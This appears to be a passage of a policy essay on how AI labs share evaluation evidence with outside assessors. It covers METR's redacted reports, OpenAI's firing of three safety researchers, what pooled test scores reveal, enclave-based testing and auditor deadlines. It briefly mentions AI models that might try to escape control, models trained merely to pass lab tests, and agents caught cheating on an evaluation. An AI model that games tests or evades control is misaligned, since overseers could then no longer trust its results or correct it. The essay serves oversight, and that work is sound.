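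METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was redacted far more heavily. It examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they covered.

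This leaves readers to trust METR's judgement, even though METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but says they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

One comparison between the public and private versions has been published. The public report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it sounds much less alarming than the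 private estimate.

Cotra (2026), who co-wrote the Hugging Face investigation, objects to redaction in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra also thinks that talk of auditing is premature, because labs don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to escape control, and outsiders can't easily tell whether training has merely taught a model to pass the labs' tests. If Cotra is right, five labs that pool the verdicts of five trusted evaluators may be averaging opinions. Publishing the evidence would let other researchers debate the methods and so improve them.

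### The OpenAI dismissals

Sharing with an evaluator also depends on whether employees know what they may say. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said that day that they had broken its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

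The three denied it in an open letter a week later. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

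OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, that the three researchers had breached its trust, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further detail, so outsiders can't tell what the researchers shared or which policy they broke.

Other employees can't tell what the rules allow either. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The researchers have an interest in making that claim, but it would be plausible even if OpenAI's account were entirely correct. If people whose work involved METR could misjudge the rules so badly, a colleague with less experience of outside evaluators would probably send nothing without asking a lawyer.

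Balesni's case also shows the weakness of letting each engineer redact material alone. The engineer has to guess which details the company considers sensitive, and may learn the answer only afterwards. A lab could write down what staff may give an evaluator and name someone who must decide unclear cases within a day or two. Letting evaluators read the files themselves reduces the problem, since fewer employees have to decide what to send. OpenAI signed up its four assessors about five weeks after the letter.

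### One test, five labs

Suppose the five labs let a trusted evaluator run the same hacking test on their strongest internal models. The test has 100 tasks, and the labs have agreed that a model scoring above 60 needs extra safeguards. The models from Labs A to E score 71, 58, 44, 35 and 22, respectively.

| What the evaluator publishes | What Lab B learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
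| Every score, with names | All its rivals' scores, and that A is 13 points ahead | Which lab is over the limit, and by how much |
| The average, 46 | Its four rivals average 43 | The typical model is under the limit |
| The highest score, 71 | One rival is 13 points ahead | Some model is well over the limit |
| "At least one is above 60" | At least one rival is over the limit | Some model is over the limit |

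Publishing named scores gives the public the most information, but it also reveals Lab A's unreleased model to its competitors. Labs would probably refuse to take part, or enter a weaker model.

The average protects A's score fairly well at first. B can subtract its own score from the total, as with incident totals, but the remaining 172 points could be split among its rivals in many ways. If B can use trackers and the labs' own publications to estimate the scores of C, D and E to within 5 points each, it can place A between 56 and 86. The average is close to useless to the public and could be harmful, because here it is well below the limit while one lab is far above it. If A's score rose to 91 next year and the others each fell by 5, the average would still be 46.

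The highest score is a much better warning, because the most capable model could do the most damage. Four labs would also learn from it that they are behind, which could push them to speed up. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several labs judge risk partly by comparison with competitors. A lab scoring 58 could point to the top score of 71 and argue that releasing its own model would add little danger.

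Publishing only whether at least one score is above 60 reveals the least to rivals. If the answer is no, the public learns that all five models are within the limit, and rivals learn hardly anything else. If the answer is yes, labs B, C, D and E can each suspect any of the other four. The evaluator has to fix the limit in advance and keep to it, because seven yes-or-no answers at different limits could reveal the highest score exactly.

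The labs may find it hard to agree on that limit. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and none got as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without giving anything measurable. Chance also affects results near the limit. If Lab A dropped out, a model that could solve 58% of such tasks on average would still score above 60 on about three tests in ten.

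I would treat released and unreleased models differently. Anyone can measure a released model, so the evaluator may as well publish its score with the lab's name. For unreleased models, the evaluator could publish only whether any lab is over the limit, and privately check that any such lab has the safeguards it promised. Without that check the warning does little good, since a lab over the limit already knows its own score and nobody else knows which lab to ask.

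### Hidden tests on hidden weights

The evaluator in this example still has to see the models, or the labs have to see the questions. Secure hardware can avoid both. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose memory is encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. An evaluation would go like this:

1. The lab and the evaluator agree on a program that loads a model, asks the questions, marks the answers and outputs a score. Both read its code.
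2. The program starts inside the enclave. The chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each side checks the signature and the fingerprint, which confirms that the agreed program is running on a genuine chip.
4. The lab sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, both encrypted so that only that enclave can unlock them.
5. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

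Limiting the output provides much of the protection. Even if the evaluator hid code in the program to smuggle out the weights, a whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than 7 bits of information, while a model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion bits.

The trials so far are small. The nonprofit OpenMined tried the approach with Anthropic and UK AISI, using GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and public biology questions as stand-ins for the secret material. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's open model Llama 3.1. The slowdown looks minor. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that running one Nvidia H100 chip in protected mode slowed most typical queries by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for larger models. A frontier model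 runs across many chips, so its slowdown could be greater.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It let them extract the signing keys from Intel and AMD chips, so an unprotected machine could pass as a protected one. A lab that housed the server could steal the questions this way, and an evaluator that housed it could steal the weights. Both sides would therefore still need a neutral body they trust to guard the room, though it would have much less to do.

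The enclave also does not confirm that the lab loaded its strongest model. The program could publish a fingerprint of the weights for an auditor to compare with the model in use, but the auditor would need access inside the lab. A score alone also does not show how the model reached it. The UK institute found cheating because its testers could read what the agents had done, whereas this program erases the transcripts. Secure hardware therefore suits a fixed set of biology questions much better than an open-ended test of an agent.

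### The deadlines for outside auditors

Labs are about to sign more of these contracts. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. Anthropic may already have done most of what is due by the first deadline, since its October announcement mentions its pledge under the accord alongside METR's new access.

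The schedule complicates pooling because companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, and the planned Standards Authority, which would certify auditors, may not exist until early 2027. Six auditors with different scopes and redaction rights would produce reports that nobody could combine. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but aren't on the list.

Companies could still put two terms in the contracts they sign this month. One would let the auditor run a test that the other companies' auditors also run, and pass the result to a neutral body. The other would give the auditor the same right METR has to disclose when a lab has cut something and whether the cut affected the conclusions. Both would be harder to get once an auditor had found something embarrassing.
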